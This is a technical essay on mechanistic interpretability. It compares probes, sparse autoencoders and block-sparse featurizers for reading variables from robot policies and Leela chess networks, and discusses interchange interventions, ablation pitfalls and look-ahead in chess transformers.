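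### Four probes for one variable

If an experimenter knows the value of some variable in every recorded state, such as whether a robot's gripper is closed, they can train a linear probe and a small neural network to predict it from the activation, and another of each to predict it from the sparse code. The experimenter trains all four probes on one set of episodes and tests them on another.

The network should be small, because a large one can memorise its training examples. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) compares a linear probe with 513 parameters to a network with 64 hidden units and about 33,000 parameters, and treats the gap between their scores as a measure of how nonlinear the encoding is. With all four probes, the pattern of scores is more informative:

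| Linear, activation | Network, activation | Linear, code | Network, code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | good | The variable lies along directions that the dictionary kept |
| good | good | poor | poor | The dictionary lost the variable, which is now in the residual |
| poor | good | poor | good | The variable depends on several directions together, and the code kept them |
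| poor | good | good | good | The encoder's thresholds did the nonlinear work |
| poor | poor | poor | poor | The activation lacks the variable, or the probes had too little data |

The encoder computes the code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. If a probe does better on the code than any probe does on the activation, the code has only made the variable easier to learn from limited data.

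When a probe does worse on the sparse code, the TopK step may be responsible, so *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also probes the encoder's output before that step. If the probe recovers the variable there, the dictionary has a suitable direction, but TopK discarded its activation.

Trying many probes on the dictionary's code and reporting only the best one would favour the dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) avoids this by using validation data to choose the best method in each group, then comparing only the chosen methods on test data. Its baselines without an SAE include networks with up to three hidden layers.

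### The exclusive-or of two variables

A large gap between the linear probe and the network does not prove that a linear dictionary is inadequate. Suppose an activation stores two binary variables $a$ and $b$ on perpendicular directions, $x = a\,c_1 + b\,c_2$, and all four combinations are equally common. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In the board game, for a circle that goes to bucket 0 or 1, let $a = 1$ if the second rule is in force and $b = 1$ if the agent chooses bucket 1. The game rejects the move exactly when the exclusive-or is 1.

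| $a$ | $b$ | Exclusive-or | Best linear regression | Threshold $a + b > \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The regression explains none of the variance, because the exclusive-or has no correlation with $a$ or with $b$. The threshold gets three of four cases right, and no other linear threshold does better. To get all four, a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + t$ would have to be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so $w_1 + w_2 + 2t$ would be positive. It would also have to be zero or negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which makes the same sum zero or negative. A network with two hidden units computes the answer exactly:

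$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The gap between the probes is as large as possible, even though a dictionary with two directions describes the activation perfectly. The activation contains only $a$ and $b$, and the nonlinear probe computes their exclusive-or.

One control is to train the same nonlinear probe on the policy's input instead of its activations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did something similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A small network trained on activations from an early layer scored 0.214 at recovering spatial relations, higher than a linear probe. The same network scored 0.218 on a plain list of the caption's words, so the activations gave it no advantage over the words alone. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on the word list, which shows that a more flexible probe doesn't always do better.

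The sparse code can change the picture again. Add a third direction, $(c_1 + c_2)/\sqrt{2}$, to the dictionary and let the encoder compute

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(a+b-1)\big)$$

The reconstruction is still exact, and the sparsity penalty falls, as it did with the combined latents for coloured shapes. The exclusive-or is $z_1 + z_2$, so a linear probe on the code predicts it perfectly. A researcher who ran only that probe might wrongly conclude that the policy represents "this move will fail" along a direction.

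The result of a linear probe on a curved representation depends on which function of the variable it is trained to predict. If a policy stores its heading $\theta$ on a circle, a linear probe recovers $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ perfectly but explains none of the variance in $\cos 2\theta$, which separates east and west from north and south. If the heading is instead encoded by 24 latents that tile the circle, with one active at a time, a linear probe explains about 98% of the variance in $\cos 2\theta$.

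### Predicting a robot's failure

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* compares linear probes on activations and on sparse codes for OpenVLA, a policy trained by imitation. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of 500 episodes across ten tasks. The researchers averaged its layer-0 activations over the image tokens and over the last 40 steps. At each time step, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the episode would fail, and tested it on 95 held-out episodes.

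The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance).

| Held-out frames | Activation | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Before the point of no return | 0.65 (0.57 to 0.74) | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.79) |

The point of no return is the time after which the policy can hardly recover. The researchers estimated it by restoring saved simulator states and running the policy four times from each. The comparison before that point includes only 25 failures, and the confidence intervals in brackets overlap widely.

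The code thus seems to preserve most of what a linear probe can learn from the activation. The code's small advantage before the point of no return may be noise, or it may come from the encoder's thresholds, as in the exclusive-or example. A nonlinear probe on the activations could help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one. The study also trained its SAE on all 500 episodes, including the held-out ones, though without their outcomes.

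It is less clear whether the probes predict failure from what the robot is doing. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across the tasks. I calculate from the published rates that predicting failure from the task alone gives an AUROC of about 0.70 on the 500 episodes. The probes reached 0.68 in the first 80 steps, so they may have detected little more than the task at that stage. Comparing episodes within each task would show whether they did.

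### Information the policy does not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is given one extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. A probe can read gender perfectly from this neuron, but the neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as it did before.

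*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* gives a possible example. Of the 30 episodes in which latent 480 was most active, 29 failed. The latent fires when the arm is almost motionless near its target, and the researchers describe such latents as markers of the outcome rather than causes of it.

To find out whether a policy uses a variable, the experimenter has to change it. A common method is the interchange intervention, which tests whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. For the board-game agent, the hypothesis might be that it works out the current rule and then picks the bucket. An invertible map $\phi$ converts each activation into new coordinates, one of which should hold the rule. The experimenter runs the agent on a base board and a source board, and builds the altered activation

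$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(x_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the rule coordinate from } \phi(x_{\text{source}})\big)$$

If the source board follows the second rule, the agent should now send the base board's circle to bucket 1. The score is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ by gradient descent to maximize this score.

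### The non-linear representation dilemma

If $\phi$ is linear, the method can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Allowing any $\phi$ makes the test meaningless, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves. If $\phi$ may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. The theorem has four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
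- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Some activation at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.

Because different inputs have different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's output itself, and return an activation that leads to that output. The paper calls this a form of extreme overfitting.

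Such maps can also be learned in practice. In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story, and the algorithm used the order in which the two names appeared. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In another experiment, a small network classified whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. The score fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, which suggested that the variables had become hard to access there, but the drop disappeared with nonlinear maps.

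Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sutter and colleagues show that even a linear map can combine a direction that merely distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output, producing what they call a parasite feature. They found such features with distributed alignment search in two language tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

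The board game, where colour is irrelevant, gives a simple example. Suppose one coordinate $p$ of the activation is 3 for red objects and −3 for blue ones, and no later layer reads it. Another coordinate $q$ determines the bucket, which is 0 if $q$ is negative and 1 if it is positive. Take a blue circle and a red circle that both have $q = -1$, so both go to bucket 0. The experimenter replaces the blue circle's diagonal coordinate $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ with the red circle's. This raises the blue circle's $p$ and $q$ by 3 each, so $q$ becomes 2 and the circle goes to bucket 1, which makes colour seem to determine the bucket. Changing $p$ alone would have left the bucket the same, showing that colour does not determine it.

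### Keeping a nonlinear claim testable

A claim about nonlinear structure is testable if it rules out most results in advance. The claim that an activation encodes heading nonlinearly is too vague for this, since almost any result would fit it. A more specific claim, that heading lies on a circle in a particular plane, predicts that rotating the activation by 90 degrees in that plane will make the agent act as if it had turned 90 degrees. The experimenter can fit the plane using some headings and then test the prediction on others.

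Testing on new values of the variable is stricter than testing on new examples of the old values. In the task with names, the nonlinear map did well on new sentences but failed when they contained names absent from the training data. For the board-game agent, the experimenter could fit the map on boards with circles and triangles and test it on stars and squares, whose buckets also change with the rule. The map should fail on an untrained copy of the network.

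If the form of the map is not fixed in advance, the experimenter can report the score for maps of increasing size. Recovering a variable with an eight-layer map is weaker evidence about the policy than recovering it with a single plane. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists similar earlier proposals for probes, such as limiting how much a probe can memorise or measuring the description length of its predictions, and notes that none settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

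Past results favour starting with linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though some variables span several dimensions. The GRU's onion code shows that small networks can represent variables nonlinearly. Neither finding is strong evidence about transformers trained by reinforcement learning.

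### Dictionaries made of blocks

Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) relax the single-direction assumption only a little. The unit of the dictionary is a block $D_g$ of $b$ directions, and its code $z_g$ is a vector of $b$ numbers:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g, \qquad z_g = E_g x + e_g$$

The encoder computes all $G$ candidate codes, keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\|z_g\|$, and sets all other blocks to zero. There is no ReLU, so the coordinates in a selected block can have either sign. With $b = 1$, the block norm is the absolute value of one number, and the BSF becomes a TopK SAE with signed latents.

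A single block with $b = 2$ can represent the heading circle with the code $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The code's norm shows whether the variable is present, and its position within the block shows the variable's value. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction, so the individual axes have no meaning.

Fel and colleagues derive this design from a statistical model. Suppose each block is absent with probability $1 - \pi$ and otherwise has a code drawn evenly from a ball, and the activation also contains Gaussian noise. With the dictionary fixed, the most probable code then minimises

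$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks})$$

The penalty depends only on how many variables are present, not on their values, which removes the incentive to tile a circle. In their version, Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that shrinks directions a block does not need. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best solution recovers the feature's subspace in a single block.

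BSFs still use a linear decoder, so they suit variables that lie on a curve within a small subspace. They don't help with an onion code, because its items all share the same directions.

### Evidence for and against blocks

Fel and colleagues tested BSFs on sums of known shapes. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's contribution that block reconstructed. Three kinds of BSF scored 0.93 to 0.97, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. On DINOv3, an image model, BSFs also described the activations in fewer bits than SAEs, and the blocks typically used two to four dimensions.

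The score on known shapes favours blocks by design, because a single latent can't reconstruct a shape that spans three dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made a fairer comparison by also grouping the SAE's latents after training. The data contained 64 straight and 64 curved features, with four present at a time. In the correlated version, some features tended to occur together.

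| Method | Recovery, independent features | Recovery, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping closes about 70% of the gap when features are independent and 56% when they are correlated. Blocks still have an advantage, but much of the apparent failure of single directions comes from reading them separately.

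Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that blocks split features, much as latents do. The two halves of a split feature were usually almost perpendicular parts of the same shape. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splitting comes from training rather than from a limit on what a block can represent. Changing the number of blocks did not help. A new selection rule, which stops overlapping blocks from firing together, raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

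The fixed block size also causes the opposite mistake. Some three-dimensional blocks absorbed up to three separate linear features, so a cloud of points inside a block does not prove that the network treats it as one variable. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried dictionaries with mixed block sizes, but every version failed. Ordinary selection chose the large blocks too often because they had larger norms, and correcting for size led to the small ones being chosen too often. On real image models, they had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see an effect, because most features were spread over several blocks.

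*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) addresses the splitting by using object labels during training. On DINOv3, the best single group for each object category detected 66% of the image crops containing it, compared with 59% for a BSF trained with the same labels but without GGF's initialisation and adaptive weighting. These figures are for categories whose labels the guided training did not use. An experimenter could guide a policy's dictionary in the same way, using the true rule or heading as the label. Finding that variable in a block would then be much weaker evidence that the policy itself had organised it that way.

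### The comparison on MolmoAct2

The most detailed comparison on a policy comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which mainly studies MolmoAct2, a robot policy that learned mostly from demonstrations. The researchers collected about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes and kept every image, text and state token separate. They trained BSFs with 21 active blocks of three dimensions and SAEs with 63 active latents, so both could use 63 numbers per activation. The SAEs were the $b = 1$ case and used the same data and training procedure.

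At a fixed number of active units, larger blocks reconstructed activations better and changed the probability of the recorded actions less, as expected, because they use more coordinates. At an equal number of coordinates, this advantage should in principle vanish, since an SAE could use the blocks' directions as its latents and choose among them more freely. The blocks did not use all their dimensions. Those with 16 dimensions had a mean stable rank (a measure of how many directions carry substantial variance) of about 5.3.

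The researchers then used linear probes on single units to decode ten variables, including the gripper's state, its position and progress through the episode. For each variable, they recorded the best score any unit achieved on held-out episodes. BSFs scored higher, especially in middle and later layers. Switching off one of a BSF's seven most active blocks also moved the arm's predicted position more, on average, than switching off one of the 21 most active latents.

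Both measures compare a block of three coordinates with a single latent, although the dictionaries had equal total budgets. A probe on a block receives three numbers, and switching off a block removes three. Comparing each block with the best group of three latents would show how much of the advantage comes from the block structure.

For the steering tests, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers looked for a small set of blocks or latents that would redirect the arm's predicted path to the other object. They kept adding units until the edit had at least 75% of the effect of replacing the whole activation, then removed any they could spare. On 52 held-out cases, they measured recovery as

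$$R = 100\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{steer}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{patch}}}{\|\Delta_{\text{patch}}\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the shift in the path's endpoint caused by the edit, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ the shift caused by replacing the activation. The Fisher BSFs in the table were trained with the Fisher-weighted error. The coordinate counts are the number of units times the block size.

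| What the edit changed | Dictionary | Units | Coordinates | Held-out recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object named, layer 3 | BSF | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| | Fisher BSF | 2.56 | 7.7 | 78.9% |
| | SAE | 3.50 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Objects seen, layer 7 | BSF | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% |
| | Fisher BSF | 16.33 | 49.0 | 88.3% |
| | SAE | 36.25 | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Target position, layer 23 | BSF | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7% |
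| | Fisher BSF | 1.08 | 3.2 | 83.9% |
| | SAE | 1.00 | 1.0 | 98.2% |

The BSF needs fewer units than the SAE at the first two sites, but the SAE needs fewer coordinates at all three. At layer 7, the BSF's 20.4 blocks contain about 61 coordinates. The SAE needs 36 and still recovers more of the effect on held-out scenes. The SAE also recovers more than the Fisher BSF at every site. (For the object named, the search with the Fisher BSF succeeded in 50 of the 52 cases.) The ordinary BSF recovers more than the SAE at layers 3 and 23, but by less than two percentage points.

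Blocks did better when the edited policy controlled a real robot. The researchers edited the word for the object at layer 3 throughout each episode and ran 60 trials per dictionary, each with new object positions.

| Result | BSF | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Arm went for the other object | 100% | 88.3% |
| Arm grasped it | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Arm put it in the basket | 93.3% | 75.0% |

BSF edits led to more completed trials than SAE edits in all six combinations of object pair and direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. More than a third of the gap came from one combination, where the instruction named the towel and the edit redirected the arm to the mouse. The BSF edits also used about seven coordinates on average, compared with 2.5 for the SAE edits, and this extra freedom may account for some of the gap.

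None of these edits tests whether the policy uses a curve. Replacing one object's representation with another's changes where a movement ends but doesn't show what happens at the values in between. At layer 23, the edit adds the same vector in every scene, and a single latent does almost as well as a block. This is expected if the relevant change lies along a direction.

The same paper describes a block in π0.5 that responds to recovery from failed grasps. It fired in 56 of 81 recorded moments of recovery and in none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers used it to find similar moments in the training data, excluded the actions there from the training loss, and retrained the policy. The new policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen a gripper that someone had closed too early, compared with 3.1 seconds before. This links the block to a real behaviour, but the experiment didn't compare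 it with an SAE, so it doesn't show that a block was needed to capture that behaviour.

To show that single directions are inadequate, an experiment would have to combine the tests that these experiments ran separately. The experimenter would choose a block of three coordinates and the best three latents on the same training episodes, then compare how well each predicts a variable in new episodes from the policy itself. If the block predicted better, the experimenter would move the activation along the curve inside the block, keeping the block's norm fixed, and check that the actions change as predicted at each point. Edits of the same length using the three latents would have to be less effective. These results would show that the policy uses a variable that a few separate latents fail to capture, although the decoder would still be linear.

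## Information spread over many latents, positions and layers

A block or small group of latents can't match a variable that the policy spreads out. The policy may divide the variable among many latents at one site, so that reading it requires combining them. It may also place parts of the variable on different tokens, or compute it again in several layers. A dictionary fitted at one site can then reconstruct the activations there well and still miss most of the variable.

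### Latents that are nearly always on

Sparse dictionaries suit variables that are usually absent, but a policy also needs variables that are always present, such as which player is ahead in a game of chess. Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on a large share of inputs, typically more than 10%. Dense latents are hard to label, and they could come from the network itself or from a fault in SAE training.

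Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested where dense latents come from, using layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarely active latents, dense latents appeared as before. The density therefore comes from the model's activations.

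Many dense latents form pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(u_i, u_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for latent $i$ and $u_i$ its direction in the dictionary. For an opposite pair both cosines are near −1, so the score is near 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Such a pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative, since each latent can cover only one sign.

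Dense latents may also fail to line up with the model's own variables. Suppose a chess policy stores material advantage $p$ along $c_1$ and king safety $q$ along a perpendicular direction $c_2$, and both are present in every position. A dictionary could contain these two directions instead:

$$u_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

It rebuilds $p = 3$, $q = 1$ exactly, with strengths of 2.83 and 1.41. Removing the contribution of $u_1$ changes both variables, taking $p$ from 3 to 1 and $q$ from 1 to −1. The matching dictionary would also need two latents, so TopK SAE training would not favour it. If the variables were sparse, states with only one of them present would favour the matching dictionary, but dense variables have no such states. Sun and colleagues name this as a limitation of their results, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense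 latents.

Some of the latents they did explain seem to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent in a pair and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting continuation resembled. For the best pairs, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may work like registers that hold whatever topic is current, although they could also represent a general property that nobody has recognised. If a policy had such a latent for its current plan, the latent's strongest activations across many games would look unrelated.

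Dense latents also turned up in an early dictionary for chess. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, studied a convolutional network from the Leela project, not a transformer. Each SAE input joined the activation for a position to the activation for a later position on either the best line of play or a worse one. An extra loss term pushed one group of latents to agree between the two lines and another group to differ. The SAE explained 81% of the variance with about 73 of its 2,048 latents active, and 177 latents fired on more than 10% of inputs. A linear classifier that used the latents to tell better lines from worse ones reached an F1 score of only 0.58. Poupart writes that the latents trained to agree did better at this than those trained to differ, but the paper's table has the opposite result.

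### Joint and single ablations

An experimenter can test whether several latents share a function by removing them one at a time and then all together. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in the log odds of the chosen action caused by removing the set $S$. The test compares $\Delta(S)$ with the sum of the individual effects, $\sum_{i \in S} \Delta(\{i\})$.

For example, suppose three latents each have strength 1, and a later layer turns their total $t$ into evidence for a move. In every row of the table, the evidence is 6 when all three are on.

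| How the later layer uses the total | Drop after removing one | Sum of the single drops | Drop after removing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2t$: each adds its part | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| $6\min(t, 1)$: any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 2)$: all three are necessary | 6 | 18 | 6 |

If any one of three latents is enough to produce a behavior, ablating them one at a time makes all three look irrelevant. Most searches for important latents rank them by single ablations, so they would miss this case.

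The comparison must use log odds because changes in probability don't add. Suppose a move has a probability of 28.75%, and each of three latents adds exactly 1 to its logit. Removing one latent lowers the probability to 12.9%, and removing all three lowers it to 2.0%. The three single drops sum to 47 percentage points, while the joint drop is 27, even though the latents' effects on the logit are additive.

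A large effect from removing several latents together should also be compared with the effect of removing equally many random latents with the same total strength, because a large edit can damage a policy whatever it removes. In the robot policy π0.5, removing 16 random latents at one layer ruined the policy, although removing single latents there had barely affected it.

Later layers can hide the effect of an ablation. They may already receive enough evidence from other latents, as in the table's middle row, or they may recompute the missing variable, since an attention layer can read again from the token where the information came from. Normalisation can also compensate. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular parts, of size 4 and 3, that both support a move, and the next step scales the vector to length 1. The parts become 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. If the larger part is removed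 before scaling, the smaller one becomes 1.0, so the total falls by 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Sun and colleagues found a related effect in Gemma. A pair of dense latents lay mostly along directions with little direct influence on the next token, but removing the pair changed the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the model spreads its probability). Most of this change vanished when they held the normalisation's scaling factor fixed. An experimenter can extend this method by also holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. If an ablation then has a larger effect than in an ordinary run, the later layers were compensating for it.

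### Leela's squares and its training

Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine, offers the best opportunity to study spread information in a strong policy. Its recent networks are transformers with 64 tokens, one for each square of the board, and attention can link any two squares in either direction. The logit of a move from square $s$ to square $t$ depends only on the final vectors of those two squares:

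$$\ell_{s \to t} = f(h_s) \cdot g(h_t)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks. An experimenter therefore knows where information about a move must end up, though it may come from anywhere on the board.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe Leela's self-play training in more detail. The tree search that chooses each move explores moves that the policy considers likely or that lead to positions with a high predicted value, and it plays the move it has visited most. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, the policy's loss for a position is

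$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Training fits the value estimate to the result of the game. The result also affects the policy, because value estimates influence which moves the search visits.

Most of the studies below use T82, a network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It learned from searches by an earlier Leela network (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). T82 never played the games it learned from, so it was trained by reinforcement learning only indirectly. Except for one check of the training objective, the experiments below use the networks without search.

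### Future moves on other squares

Jenner and colleagues asked whether T82 represents moves it has yet to make. They chose 22,500 puzzles that T82 solves and a weaker Leela network does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the winning move no longer works. They then ran T82 on the original board, replacing the activation of one square at one layer with the corresponding activation from the altered board.

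In layer 10, copying the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's target, copying the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the last layers, the first move's target (g6) mattered most. So a dictionary fitted to g6 at layer 10 could reconstruct the activations there perfectly and still miss information that determines whether the knight should move to g6.

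One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry this information back. Removing its link from the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect. Much of the information is therefore concentrated in one of about 1.5 million attention weights rather than spread over many.

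Other parts of the look-ahead are more distributed. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, scattered over the layers, that link squares by the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they removed the links out of that move's target square from all heads for the piece that makes the move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while the same edit in the heads for other pieces had little effect. They didn't compare the joint effect with the sum of the effects of editing each head alone, so it is unclear how much the heads duplicate one another.

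They also trained a probe to find the third move's target square, and it was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The probe scores each candidate square $y$ together with the known target $t_1$ of the first move:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned. Because the score multiplies vectors from two squares, it does not show that either square alone encodes the future move. If a dictionary $D$ reconstructs the activations at the two squares as $D z_y$ and $D z_{t_1}$, the score becomes a weighted sum of products of latents, one from each square. A linear dictionary could preserve the information, but someone examining one square at a time would not find it.

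*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer puzzles. Information about the fifth move affected the output in most kinds of puzzle, and a probe could detect the seventh move with low accuracy. In puzzles with two equally good lines, disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line.

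The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed, as in the g6 example. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had much effect. The network might spread look-ahead over several heads in those positions, or it might not look ahead there at all. Cruz acknowledges that the method can miss distributed effects. Removing several heads together would help decide between these explanations.

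A policy can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy head to the activations after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles; for example, the probe for the third move was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP changed the choice.

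The late layers seem to favour safe play. Changing the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The training objective is probably not the cause, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. A dictionary fitted to a middle layer can therefore correctly identify the move the network has worked out there and still predict the wrong action.

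### Sparse modules for every layer

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went beyond single sites by fitting sparse modules to every layer of BT4, a newer Leela network. BT4 also has 15 layers, but its vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768. For each MLP they trained a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. For each attention layer they trained a low-rank sparse attention module, in which every latent has its own attention pattern $A$, reads one number from each square and writes along one direction. Its strength on square $i$ is

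$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of square $j$ and $w$ is the latent's reading direction. Each term of the sum shows how much one square contributed, so an experimenter can trace information across the board.

Each module has 16,384 latents and keeps 30 active per square. One position therefore has 28,800 active transcoder latents across all squares and layers, and as many attention latents. The modules were trained on 800 million square activations from about 12.5 million positions in human games on Lichess. BT4's own games may well reach different positions.

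Each module explains more than 60% of the variance of the outputs it predicts, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues do not measure how well BT4 plays with the modules in place. Their section on faithfulness gives only reconstruction errors, and their puzzle scores, such as 99.6% on mates in one, are for the unmodified network. Errors could easily accumulate across 30 imperfect modules in a row, so it remains open whether the modules together would pass a substitution test.

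To check what individual latents mean, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each and tested it on up to 1,000 activations. In the table, precision is the share of the latent's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares where the latent fires.

| What the rule describes | Module and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
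| Square an enemy rook covers along its rank | Attention, 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square an own bishop can reach | Attention, 7 | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Square an own bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where own queen or rook gives check | Transcoder, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Any square, if the position's value is above 0.8 | Transcoder, 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Target square of the network's top move | Transcoder, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
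| Source square of the network's top move | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Low recall can mean that several latents together represent one variable. The latent for the source square fires on fewer than one in fifty of the squares it should mark, so other latents must mark the rest if the layer represents this variable at all. Lin and colleagues suspect that latents with low recall represent finer distinctions than their rules describe.

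One latent fires when the value of the position is high and another when it is low. Either can be active on all 64 squares at once, so removing one of them from a single square would probably change little.

### A queen mate on h7

In Lin and colleagues' main case, White can mate in one by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of 28.75%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7 (fxg7+). BT4 solves almost all mates in one, so this case may not represent its ordinary play.

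Three attention latents, in layers 1, 7 and 8, bring information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Lin and colleagues masked the link from d3 to h7 in all three, which lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%, a drop of only 0.28 in log odds. The effect may be small because other latents carry the same information, because later layers compensate, or because part of the signal passes through attention that the sparse modules fail to reproduce.

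Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect to several layers representing the same variable. The similar output directions of the three latents support this explanation, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.97 compared with 0.17 for random pairs. They state that removing any one such latent has a weak effect. However, they give no figures for removing these three singly or together, so readers can't compare the joint and single effects for their main example.

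A dictionary fitted to one site might still capture information spread in this way. A transcoder or sparse attention module describes what one layer adds to the residual stream, while an SAE on the stream describes the sum of everything added so far. If three layers write along nearly the same direction on h7, an SAE fitted after layer 8 could represent the total with one latent. Nobody has tested this on BT4. However, a dictionary applied only to h7 cannot show where the information came from, so it would not reveal any contribution from the bishop's own square.

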